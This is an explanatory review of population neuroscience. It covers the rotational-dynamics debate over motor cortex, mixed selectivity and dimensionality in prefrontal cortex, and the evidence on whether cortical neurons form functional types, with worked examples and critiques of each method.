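The idea that motor cortex is a dynamical system goes back at least to 1992, according to a short history by the Simons Foundation (2020), but it was hard to test without recordings from many neurons. The neurons could be recorded separately, as they were in seven of the nine reaching datasets that Churchland and colleagues used. Those seven contained 469 neurons in total, recorded with single electrodes. The other two came from implanted electrode arrays and contained 364 recordings of single cells or small clusters. Four monkeys made 27 to 108 kinds of reach per dataset, some straight and some curved around obstacles.

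The researchers developed a method called jPCA, which works as follows:

1. Average each cell's rate over repeats of the same reach, then subtract its average over all the reaches. This leaves only the ways in which reaches differ.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the six axes along which the population varies most.
3. Within those six dimensions, fit dx/dt = Mx by least squares, but require M to be skew-symmetric, so that swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign. Such a matrix can rotate the state but cannot stretch or shrink it.
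4. Plot the activity on the plane in which M rotates fastest.

The state turned through part of a circle during the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity. It turned in the same direction for every reach in a dataset, even when the hand curved the opposite way. Rotations also appeared in the nervous systems of a swimming leech and a walking monkey, whose movements are rhythmic, but they were unexpected in a single reach.

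The plane with the strongest rotation contained 28% of the variance on average, nearly as much as the second and third principal components together (29%), so it held a substantial part of the activity. In most datasets, activity rotated at different speeds in two or three planes, which together contained 50 to 70% of the variance. These percentages measure how much activity lies in a plane rather than how well a rotation describes it. To measure the quality of the fit, Churchland and colleagues compared the rotation-only M with the best unrestricted M. The rotation-only M fitted the neural data nearly as well.

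The percentages, including the 28%, are shares of the differences between reaches, not of all the cells' activity, because the first step subtracts the average. Later work found that the largest component of motor cortex activity reflects when a movement happens and is nearly the same for every reach, so the subtraction removes most of it.

The researchers ran the same analysis on muscle recordings and on two sets of simulated cells, one tuned to velocity and the other to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. None rotated consistently. The researchers also compared fast and slow reaches. If cells encode velocity, their activity should unfold faster in a fast reach, but if M is fixed, the rotation speed should stay the same. The fitted rotation speeds were slightly lower for fast reaches, at 8.8 against 9.8 radians per second in one monkey and 12.2 against 13.5 in another,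 and the rotations were larger. This result is better evidence for the dynamical view than the rotations themselves, because most theories of motor cortex predicted the opposite.

Churchland and colleagues rebuilt the activity of a shoulder muscle from one fast and one slow rotation to explain how rotations could drive a movement that is not rhythmic. In one dataset, the rotations ran at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second. The correlation with the real recordings was between 0.97 and 0.99. Because they fitted the size and starting angle of both rotations separately for each reach, the close fit shows only that rotations could produce such signals, not that motor cortex uses them in this way.

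The dynamical view also suggests how a monkey can plan a reach without starting it. If a muscle responds to the sum of two cells that both rest at 20, the states (30, 10) and (10, 30) can represent two different plans while the sum stays at its resting value of 40. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, found that activity during planning and activity during movement occupy sets of dimensions at right angles to each other. This complicates the picture in which the state starts in a plane and rotates within it, because the activity must first pass from the planning dimensions to the movement dimensions.

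The Transmitter's *How to teach this paper* calls the 2012 study foundational and puts its citations at nearly 1,500.

### Rotations from timing alone

Two neurons whose firing rates peak a quarter-cycle apart are enough to trace a circle when those rates are plotted against each other. Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, argued that the 2012 result amounted to little more than this.

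They took one of the original datasets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, and sorted the neurons by when their average firing rate peaked. A wave of activity ran through the population in roughly the same order for every reach. They then simulated 218 neurons with no tuning. Each simulated neuron had a single bump of activity, which came 1 millisecond after the previous neuron's bump and had a random height for each reach.

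At first, every reach had the same wave, and jPCA returned only noise because its first step, subtracting the average across reaches, removed the wave. Delaying the whole wave by 150 milliseconds in half of the reaches made jPCA return circles. The subtraction then left two patterns, one for each half, that were mirror images of each other apart from the random heights, and each pattern still passed through the neurons in order. When all the neurons peaked together instead, jPCA found no circles even with delays between reaches.

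Lebedev and colleagues considered the subtraction arbitrary, and without it jPCA found circles in the simulated wave. They also used regression to turn the real recordings into a figure of eight, which nobody would call a mechanism of motor cortex, and the fitted weights worked even on reaches left out of the fit. They added that jPCA would find rotations even in neurons pooled from different monkeys, which cannot form one circuit.

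This is a serious objection to inferring a mechanism from a plot. A consistent order of firing might come from a circuit that generates its own activity, from a shared input, or from signals that pass through several stages. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger had shown in 2016 that simulated cells tuned to velocity also produce rotations if their delays vary enough, so the absence of rotations in the 2012 simulations ruled out less than it seemed to.

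The case against the subtraction is weaker, because the subtraction is meant to remove what all reaches share, and the wave is mostly shared. Lebedev and colleagues also shuffled the real data by reassigning each neuron's responses to different reaches, independently of the other neurons. This kept the order of firing but disrupted how neurons change together from one reach to another. Standard jPCA then found no circles. They concluded that the shuffled data were unsuitable for the method, and recovered the circles by delaying the responses in half of the reaches by 100 milliseconds. But delaying every neuron together creates a coordinated difference between reaches, which is the kind of difference the shuffling had removed. The original circles therefore depended on more than the shared wave.

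### Surrogate data

Shuffling is an imperfect control because it destroys simple properties of the data along with the interesting ones. Firing rates change smoothly, neurons are correlated, and similar reaches produce similar activity. Any of these properties can make random data look organised. Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham, in *Structure in neuronal population recordings* (2017), proposed testing population findings against surrogate data that keep these properties but are otherwise as random as possible.

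They arranged the recordings in a block with neurons along one side, times along another and reaches along the third. For each side they measured the averages and the covariances, which describe how strongly its entries vary together. They then generated many random blocks with the same averages and covariances, ran the original analysis on each and counted how often the structure was as strong as in the real data. If a tenth of the random blocks match the real result, the averages and covariances are a plausible explanation for it. Interpretability researchers later adopted a related control for sparse autoencoders, in which they train the autoencoders on networks with random weights.

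Motor cortex activity fitted linear dynamics significantly better than the surrogates did, so smoothness and correlation alone do not explain the 2012 result. But the surrogates preserve the covariances between neurons and those between times separately, and on average no surrogate neuron consistently leads another. Real data with a consistent order of firing can therefore fit better than the surrogates whatever produces the order, so the test does not answer the objection from Lebedev and colleagues.

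Michaels and colleagues had used a control that comes closer to distinguishing dynamics from tuning with varying delays. They shuffled each neuron's responses across reaches while preserving the overall correlations between neurons. The rotations in motor cortex and in a simulated dynamical system depended on which responses belonged to the same reach, while those in simulated tuned cells with varying delays did not. Lebedev and colleagues objected that some of these shuffles also made the data unsuitable for jPCA.

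### What survived

The coordinated differences between reaches survived, and one test of them does not involve circles. If dx/dt = Mx holds, the starting state determines the rest, and in two dimensions every reach is a weighted sum of the same two patterns of activity, so adding more kinds of reach does not require more patterns. If neurons are instead tuned to a few external variables, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of a few patterns, so adding more neurons does not require more patterns. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure* (Seely, Kaufman and colleagues, 2016) compared these two kinds of simplicity and found that only dynamical models matched the primary motor cortex. Churchland, Cunningham and Shenoy co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent check, but the test is hard to pass by timing alone, because the simulation Lebedev and colleagues used, with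 its random heights, would need about as many patterns as there are reaches.

A rotation in neural activity is no longer sufficient evidence of a generator inside motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in both motor cortex and somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the body, when a sudden load pushed a monkey's arm. Neural activity moves the arm, and the arm's new position changes the signals returning to the brain. This loop through the body can also produce activity that looks like dx/dt = Mx. But feedback from the arm cannot explain the start of a reach, because the neural state changes for about 150 milliseconds before the hand moves.

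*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* proposes another source of the rotations, a wave that crosses the cortex and reaches each electrode at a different time. It lists studies that applied jPCA outside motor cortex, including in the visual and prefrontal cortex of monkeys and the auditory cortex of mice. But the method does not always find rotations, even in primary motor cortex, where they are weak or absent when monkeys grasp objects without reaching.

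## 2013 to 2020: mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for following rules and holding things in mind. Its cells were at least as hard to label as those of motor cortex. After monkeys learn a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells take part in it. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) points out that if each cell could do only one job, two or three such tasks would use up all the area's cells.

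In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues, including Miller and Fusi, argued that responding to mixtures makes cells useful, because a very simple readout can then solve problems that it cannot solve from specialised cells. If this is right, experimenters who look for cells with one clear preference will miss many of the cells that matter most for a complex task.

### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

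Let a and b be two variables in a task, each either 0 or 1, such as which of two pictures is on the screen and which of two rules applies. One equation covers every possible set of average rates in the four conditions:

r = β₀ + β₁·a + β₂·b + β₃·ab

A neuron has pure selectivity if β₁ or β₂ is the only nonzero coefficient besides the constant β₀. It has linear mixed selectivity if β₁ and β₂ are both nonzero and β₃ is zero, so that the two effects add. If β₃ is nonzero, the effect of the picture depends on the rule, and the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, for example, sorts recorded neurons by fitting the equation first without the product term and then with it.

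*Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows how one small circuit can produce all three kinds of selectivity. A neuron adds up the signals from a picture cell and a rule cell, and fires in proportion to how far the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose each active input contributes 10. With a threshold of 0, the neuron's rate is 0 when neither input is active, 10 when one is and 20 when both are, which is linear mixing. With a threshold of 15, it fires only when both are active, at a rate of 5, which is nonlinear mixing. If the threshold is 0 and the rule cell is disconnected, the neuron responds only to the picture, which is pure selectivity. Real neurons have thresholds, and their synapses and branches add further nonlinearities, so a cell with varied inputs will mix them nonlinearly unless something keeps it within its linear range.

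Random wiring would therefore produce plenty of mixed selectivity, but models with fixed random connections only partly matched prefrontal recordings when Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) compared them in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*. The match improved when they rewired the network with a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together.

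The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter chooses. A cell whose rate follows the size of a reward multiplied by its probability has nonlinear mixed selectivity for size and probability, but pure selectivity for expected value. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022), in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, use a similar example to argue for measuring the dimension of the population's activity instead of labeling single cells. The dimension depends on which trials the experimenter counts as the same condition, but not on the variables used to describe the conditions. Interpretability researchers call an artificial neuron polysemantic when it responds to several apparently unrelated things, and that label can also depend on the variables they choose.

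### An XOR that specialised cells cannot support

A mouse that smells an unfamiliar fruit on another mouse's breath will later prefer that fruit. If there are two fruits, the mouse should eat when the fruit matches the smell and refuse when it doesn't. Tye and colleagues use this as a natural example of the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

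Suppose that three neurons code a, b and a + b, and that a fourth codes the product ab:

| a | b | a + b | ab | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A linear decoder compares a weighted total of the rates with a threshold. With only the first three neurons and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, the totals for the middle two rows are w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₃. The totals for the top and bottom rows are 0 and w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃. Each pair adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃. To compute XOR, the decoder must put both middle totals above the threshold and the other two below it. The middle pair would then have the larger sum, so no choice of weights works. In activity space, the four conditions are the corners of a parallelogram, and no straight cut can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

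The fourth neuron moves one corner out of the plane, so the conditions become the corners of a tetrahedron. The decoder can now compute a + b − 2ab, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four rows. The neuron that codes a + b doesn't help, because its rate is the sum of two rates the decoder already has.

There are 16 ways to label four conditions with 0 or 1. A linear decoder can produce all 16 from the tetrahedron, but only 14 from the flat arrangement, where it fails at XOR and its reverse. The gap widens quickly with more variables. With three binary variables, a linear decoder reading pure and linear mixed cells can produce 104 of the 256 labellings. With four, it can produce 1,882 of 65,536, or less than 3%.

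To reach all of them, the population needs different kinds of nonlinear mixing. Kaufman and colleagues note that if every cell has the same nonlinear component, adding more cells doesn't raise the dimension. For three variables, the cells together have to cover ab, ac, bc and abc, or equivalent mixtures.

This argument assumes that the readout is linear. Fusi and colleagues chose that assumption because a single neuron can perform a weighted sum with a threshold, so the next cell should be able to read anything a linear decoder can. But a downstream circuit with one more layer could receive a and b from specialised cells and compute ab. The algebra therefore shows that some cells between the senses and the muscles must mix nonlinearly if the animal is to solve an XOR, but not where those cells are or how many the brain needs. Tye and colleagues accept that a network trained on one such task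 may contain only a few specific mixtures. In their view, a wide variety of mixtures helps when an animal has to switch between many tasks, because it can then learn a new one by changing only the readout.

### Twenty-four conditions in a memory task

Rigotti and colleagues looked for this variety in the activity of 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, the monkey gripped a bar, looked at the centre of a screen and saw two objects one after the other, with a delay after each. In recognition blocks, it then saw a test sequence and had to release the bar if the sequence matched. In recall blocks, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks together had 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

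Many cells had preferences that nobody would think to test for. One cell responded to object C when it came first, and more strongly in recognition blocks. Another responded mostly to A or D as the second object, but only in recall blocks where C had come first.

The researchers then removed each cell's classical selectivity for the task, which is what experimenters normally look for. A cell has this selectivity if its average firing rate over all 12 pairs of objects differs between recognition and recall. They added noise to each cell's responses to make the two averages equal, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. They then trained a linear decoder to tell the two tasks apart, pooling cells from different recording sessions into one artificial population.

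A hypothetical cell shows how information can survive this treatment. In recognition blocks, it fires at 30 spikes per second for object C and 10 for object D, and in recall blocks it fires at 20 for both. It averages 20 in both tasks, so a standard test would find no task selectivity. Yet a decoder that classifies the task as recognition whenever the rate is above 25, and as recall otherwise, is right in three of the four conditions.

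In the intact population, decoding accuracy for the task and for each object peaked near 100%. When the researchers removed classical selectivity for the task, decoding accuracy for the task began at chance, then climbed steadily through the trial towards the intact level. It also rose with the number of cells. The results were similar when they removed selectivity for the first or second object, or subtracted the whole linear part of each cell's response.

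The climb from chance makes sense given the growing number of conditions. Before the first object appears, each task has only one condition, so equal average rates across the two tasks leave nothing to decode. Once there are 24 conditions, equal averages rule out only a perfect separation, and a decoder could in principle classify 23 of them correctly. After this treatment, an experimenter comparing the average rates of one cell at a time would still conclude that the area carried no information about the task.

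### Estimating dimension by counting labellings

The flat and tetrahedral arrangements are easy to tell apart on paper, but noise in real recordings pushes every measured average slightly off any plane. Simply counting the axes needed to contain the averages would therefore always give the maximum. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many labellings of the conditions a linear decoder could learn from some trials and reproduce on others. Noise changes from trial to trial, so a separation that relies on it fails the second step. They converted the number of successful labellings, N, into a dimension:

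d = log₂ N

For 24 conditions, the largest possible N is 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, which gives a dimension of 24. This scale counts the decoder's adjustable threshold as one dimension, so a tetrahedron gets a dimension of 4 rather than 3. The formula is accurate only when there are many conditions.

In the delay after the second object, the estimated number of dimensions levelled off near 24. Simulated cells with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise gave fewer than 8. Even without noise, they could reach at most 8, because each of the two object positions has four possible values and adds three dimensions, the task adds one, and the threshold adds one. Cells with pure selectivity could therefore support only a few hundred labellings, compared with millions for the recorded cells.

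The value of 24 is partly an extrapolation. To extend the estimate beyond the 237 recorded cells, the researchers made artificial cells by swapping the identities of the objects in real recordings. They first checked that this swapping did not add dimensions of its own. The number of task conditions sets the maximum, so a task with four conditions could not have given a value above 4, however many cells the researchers recorded.

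A population could also reach a dimensionality of 24 if each cell responded to exactly one condition. Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out because a typical cell was active in many conditions and the most selective cells contributed little to the high dimensionality.

If the monkeys use the mixed activity, its dimension should fall when they make mistakes. The researchers could test this only in the recall task, because the monkeys made too few errors in the other task, and only with the 121 cells that had enough error trials. The dimension was lower on error trials. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the responses, and differences in the number of trials, average firing rates or variability did not account for it. According to Fusi and colleagues, a decoder could still identify both objects accurately on those trials, so the monkeys had apparently not just missed or forgotten one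 of them.

A later experiment tested an XOR directly by having mice combine a sample cue with a test cue to decide which way to turn. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less XOR information per cell on error trials than on correct trials with identical cues. The drop was smaller in V1.

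Neither experiment manipulated the mixing itself. A lapse of attention, for instance, could both lower the dimension and cause the error, so these results support the theory but don't prove that the animals depend on high-dimensional activity.

### Separability against generalisation

If a population responds to each condition with its own unrelated pattern, a decoder can learn any labelling of the conditions, but training it on some of them doesn't help it label the rest. Decoders generalize better from flat arrangements because changing one variable has the same effect on the population whatever the value of the other.

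A small change to the XOR example makes the conflict visible. Let the first two neurons code a and b, and let a third fire at a rate g when exactly one of them is 1. The coding direction for a is the step in activity space from a = 0 to a = 1. When b is 0, this step is (1, 0, g), and when b is 1, it is (1, 0, −g). Now train a decoder to read a using only the two conditions with b = 0, placing its boundary halfway between them, and test it on the two with b = 1:

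| g | Cosine between the two coding directions | XOR separable? | Decoder for a in the untrained conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No | Both right |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes | Both right |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | Both on the boundary |
| 2 | −0.6 | Yes | Both wrong |

The row with g = 0.5 shows that the two goals are compatible. A modest distortion of the flat arrangement makes XOR readable, and the decoder for a still works in the new conditions. With noise, the goals conflict again, because the gap between the two XOR groups is only g wide, while the gap for a is 1. A small g leaves XOR hard to read, and a large g stops the decoder for a from generalising.

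A feature learned by a sparse autoencoder also has one fixed direction, so it can represent a variable across contexts only if the variable's coding directions in those contexts are nearly parallel.

It is less clear whether nonlinear mixing makes a code more fragile, because the effect depends on how the cells mix their inputs and on what the readout has to recover. Kaufman and colleagues warn that a modest change in firing rates can turn one condition's pattern into that of a very different condition. However, nonlinear mixing can also move the patterns further apart, and *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) shows that it can help unreliable neurons transmit information reliably.

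### Testing decoders on conditions they have not seen

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured the property in the last column of the table with cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). Ordinary decoding trains and tests a decoder on different trials from the same conditions. CCGP is the decoder's performance when it is trained on some conditions and tested on others, averaged over the possible ways to split the conditions. They call a variable abstract if its CCGP is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random positions in activity space. They also calculated a parallelism score, the average cosine between a variable's coding directions, as in the second column.

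Two monkeys saw one of four familiar images on each trial and had to either release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses earned juice for two of the images. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning, and later reversed back. In the trials the researchers analysed, no visible cue showed the current set of rules, which they call the context. After a reversal, the monkeys got the first image wrong but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they had evidently worked out that the rules change together.

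The four images and two contexts give eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, the value of the outcome and the correct action. Most of the others have no obvious meaning. Bernardi and colleagues define shattering dimensionality as the average accuracy of a linear decoder over all 35 splits. It is a score between 0.5 (chance) and 1, not a number of dimensions, so it is not on the same scale as the estimate of 24.

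They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. Just before the cells could respond to a new image, their activity still reflected the previous trial. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas, and a decoder could read most of the 35 splits. But CCGP was above chance for very few splits. It was above chance for context and value in all three areas, but for action only in the two prefrontal areas, even though an ordinary decoder could also read action from the hippocampus.

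If the population had coded only context, value and action, and their effects had simply added, the eight conditions would have formed the corners of a box. Even without noise, a linear decoder can fully separate the two groups in only 7 of the 35 equal splits of those corners. The researchers simulated noisy boxes with sides chosen to reproduce the measured CCGP. The measured shattering dimensionality exceeded the simulated average by more than ten standard deviations, so the recorded arrangement was a distorted box, much like the one in the row with g = 0.5.

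Once the image appeared, shattering dimensionality rose to about 0.88 in all three areas. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoding of context was about 90% accurate, yet CCGP for context fell to chance. The timing fits the theory, because the monkey now had to combine the image with the context to choose a response, and the reversal of the rules makes this an XOR problem. However, the monkey decided too quickly for the researchers to measure CCGP during the decision, and their longer window also includes activity from afterwards.

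CCGP for context, measured before the monkey responded, was lower on error trials than on correct trials, by 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding was also lower on error trials, by 0.05 to 0.07, but with uncertainties about three times as large. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two measures because the difference in ordinary decoding was not significant. The data therefore link CCGP to performance, but they don't show that ordinary decoding is unrelated to performance.

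The decoder was tested on conditions left out of its training, but the monkeys had experienced all of them many times. Bernardi and colleagues assume that CCGP predicts how an animal would generalise to something new, but they did not test this.

They tested the method on an artificial network, where they knew what the training required. They trained a network with two layers of 100 units to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was greater than 4. In the second layer, ordinary decoding was nearly perfect for all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four, so decoding accuracy could not show which splits the network had been trained on. Only the two trained splits had a CCGP significantly above chance.

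CCGP can also fall below chance, as in the last row of the table. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, a decoder trained to tell left from right using activity related to a person's own position scored 0.73 for the position of the prey they were chasing and 0.32 for the prey they were ignoring. At 0.32, the decoder usually gave the opposite answer, so the activity still distinguished left from right, but the coding direction had flipped.

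### Learning, and the cost of mixing everything

Abstract arrangements can develop through training. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, published in 2026, followed monkeys as they learned the same kind of context with two sets of coloured stimuli. Early in training, a cell's selectivity for context in one set did not predict its selectivity in the other (correlation −0.15, not significant). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on one set worked on the other.

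An intervention also provides some evidence for the trade-off. In *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation*, high-frequency stimulation raised the dimension of cortical activity before a movement, and decoders generalised less well across conditions. Stimulation can disrupt many things at once, so the higher dimension may not have caused the poorer generalisation.

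Mixing all the variables would require far too many cells. Twenty binary variables have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, and the maximum dimension grows with that number. Tye and colleagues point out that an animal rarely needs all the variables at once. If one task uses ten of them and another uses the other ten, the number of combinations falls to 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048, provided that something keeps the two sets separate.

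They propose two ways the brain might do this. Rhythmic electrical activity could bring one group of cells closer to its firing threshold while holding another back. Chemicals such as dopamine could do the same through receptors that only some cells carry. In the prefrontal cortex, dopamine strengthens signals about unpleasant events in cells that project to one part of the brainstem, and suppresses cells that project to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. This is evidence that a chemical can favour one group of cells over another, but it is still a hypothesis that the brain uses this to choose which variables get mixed for a task.

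## 2014 to 2026: how far the population view holds

Mixed selectivity may be useful whether or not the cells of an area fall into types. An area could contain a few types, each with its own response to the task, in which case an experimenter could describe the area by describing one cell of each type. Or its cells could respond in so many different ways that they can't be sorted, and a catalogue of tuned cells would leave out most of the area. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that Lorenzo Posani co-organised a packed session on this question at the 2023 Cosyne conference on computational neuroscience, and was surprised by how vehement the discussion was.

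### Two studies of rats

Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, recorded from rats' posterior parietal cortex, which receives signals from several senses. (Anne Churchland, not the Churchland of the motor cortex studies, is the author here.) The rats judged whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. The researchers compared each cell's responses with those of the cells that responded most similarly. If the cells came in types, these nearest neighbours would be more alike than in a random scatter, but they were not. Preferences for a choice or a sense were spread across the cells with no sign of categories.

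Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, came to the opposite conclusion about the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging what an option is worth. Rats made decisions that depended on both an uncertain stimulus and the reward on offer. A clustering algorithm sorted the cells into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in the decision. Cells that send their output to the striatum, which helps select actions, carried a single variable, a measure of overall value. This last finding is hard to attribute to the clustering algorithm, because the researchers identified those cells by their wiring.

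Both studies could be right, since they covered different brain areas and tasks. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Posani attributes many of the field's conflicting results to such differences.

The two camps also tend to look at different things. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a table with one row per neuron and one column per condition. Each column is a point in activity space, and each row is a point in a space with one axis per condition, where neurons of the same type would form a cluster.

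A population can have clumps in the second space or lack them without any change in the first. Take 1,000 cells that rest at 20 spikes per second. In one version, a light adds 10 to the rate of 500 cells and a tone adds 10 to the rate of the other 500. In the other, the light adds 10·cos φ to a cell's rate and the tone adds 10·sin φ, with the angle φ spread evenly around the circle from cell to cell. The first population has two types of cell and the second has none, but in both, the light and the tone each move the population's state by about 224 spikes per second, at right angles to each other. If the noise is the same in every direction, a linear decoder does equally well with either population, so we cannot infer from successful decoding whether an area has cell types.

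### Looking for clusters in the mouse cortex

Posani and colleagues applied the same test to many areas, using recordings from mice that all performed the same task. Nature published the study on 15 July 2026 as "Rarely categorical, highly separable representations along the cortical hierarchy" (*The Brain as a Network of Meaning*). It covers more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the cortex (SciTechDaily, *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible Than*, 2026). The numbers below come from the 2024 preprint, which covered 13,733 neurons, also in 43 regions.

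The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose laboratories run identical experiments. A mouse saw a stimulus on the left or right of a screen and earned water by turning a wheel to bring the stimulus to the centre. In each block of trials the researchers analysed, the stimulus appeared on one side 80% of the time, so the mouse could learn which side was more likely.

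The researchers modelled each cell's firing as a weighted sum of eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the choice, the outcome, wheel speed, whisking and licking. The weights could change over the course of a trial. The researchers summed each variable's weights over time to give each cell a selectivity profile of eight numbers. On average, the model explained 16% of the variance in a cell's activity.

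They then dropped cells for which the model was little better than a simple average for each condition, and any region with fewer than 50 cells left. This left about 20 regions in the test for clusters, although the headline figure is 43.

To look for types, they used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters, and measured the quality of the result with the silhouette score. In its usual form, a cell's score is

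s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other cells in its cluster and b its average distance to the cells of the nearest other cluster. A score near 1 means a tight, well-separated cluster, and a score near 0 means that the cell lies on a border. But k-means always returns clusters, even where there are none. Cells spread perfectly evenly along a line score 0.63 on average if the algorithm cuts the line in half.

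Posani and colleagues therefore needed to know how high a score they would get from data without any types. They drew artificial cells from a single Gaussian distribution, which has no clusters, and matched the number of cells, the averages and the covariances to the real data. As with the surrogate data for motor cortex, they repeated the whole analysis on many such sets. They counted a region as categorical only if its real score was significantly higher than the artificial ones, after correcting for the number of regions tested.

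Three regions passed the test: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that serves the upper limb. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a prefrontal area, the sorted cells also seemed to form groups, but the artificial cells scored just as well. Clustering weakened from the sensory to the cognitive end of the cortex (correlation −0.63). The correlation was almost the same (−0.62) when the researchers used average firing rates in 16 conditions instead of the fitted profiles.

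In the primary visual cortex, the variables that contributed most to the clusters were the block, whisking, contrast and choice. In the auditory cortex, they were reward and whisking. The clusters in these sensory areas were therefore not the feature detectors of the 1960s. Posani and colleagues suggest that sensory areas inherit the clusters from their various inputs and that later areas mix them. Anne Churchland, who helped collect the recordings but not analyse them, told The Transmitter that a brain is easier to organise if axons do not need precise targets.

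### How much the missing clusters prove

A region can fail the test because it has no types or because it has too few cells for the test to detect them. To show that the test can find clusters, the researchers pooled cells from regions that had failed it on their own. The pooled somatomotor regions were strongly clustered, at about seven standard deviations above the artificial data, because different regions within the group specialise in different things. Posani compares this with voting maps, which show clear blocs from a distance and mixed opinions up close. Pooling also gave the test more cells, so the result does not show that the test would have found types in a single small region. There is stronger evidence that the prefrontal regions lack types, because they remained unclustered even when pooled.

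The choice of variables also limits the result. The eight variables do not include confidence or reward size, so the analysis could have missed the kinds of cell that Hirokawa and colleagues described. A region without clusters also need not consist of generalists. If every cell responded mainly to whisking, some strongly and some weakly, the profiles would form one continuous cloud, and the test would find no types even though the cells all did the same thing. The diversity of the measured profiles makes this unlikely as a general explanation, but the possibility means that "no types" and "each cell does many things" need separate evidence.

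In the Zuckerman Institute release, Stefano Fusi, a senior author of the study, accepts that specialised neurons exist but calls them exceptions. He told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in emotional, real-world situations, where chemicals such as dopamine play a larger part.

A type of cell may also keep the same function while the information it represents changes. Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026) describes a study of clusters of prefrontal neurons that perform the same computation in different tasks, while the information they store changes from sensory input to action plans. Sorting cells by the variables they respond to in one task could miss such a cluster.

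### Nearly every grouping is readable

If a region has exactly k types of cell and the cells of each type respond identically, the whole population can do no more than k single cells. Posani and colleagues worked out how quickly this limit relaxes when the cells within a type differ. They measured dimension with the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Four equal variances give a PR of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6, because one direction dominates. For M conditions and k clusters placed at random, the highest possible PR is

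PRmax = M·k(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

where σ is the spread of the cells within each cluster. With 16 conditions and four perfectly tight clusters, this gives 3.0. If σ rises to 1, the same four clusters allow 7.8. Loose types therefore restrict a population much less than strict ones do.

The measured PR rose along the cortex from sensory to cognitive regions (correlation 0.75). The formula predicted it fairly well, with a slope of 1.03 between predicted and measured values, although the standard error of 0.28 makes that slope imprecise.

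They also measured shattering dimensionality, this time as the proportion of ways to split the conditions into two groups that a linear decoder can learn. For each region, they first merged any conditions that a decoder could not tell apart, which left between 5 conditions, in a somatosensory region, and 16, in the secondary motor cortex. In almost every region, the decoder could learn about 90% or more of the splits they tried. The proportion was about the same in the primary visual cortex, which has clusters, as in the anterior cingulate cortex, which has none.

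This result weakens both camps' stronger claims. A simple readout can split conditions in almost any way even when cells form clusters, so an area can have functional types and still be flexible. But a readable split is less impressive than it sounds. A flat cut can always divide sixteen points scattered at random in a space with 50 axes, however the points are grouped, so only noise or strong structure would stop the decoder. A split also counted as readable at 65% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%. And because the researchers merged conditions first, a near-maximal score in a region with 5 conditions means much less than the same score in a region with 16. Posani and colleagues point out that random nonlinear connections already produce high-dimensional activity, so learning may have contributed little to it.

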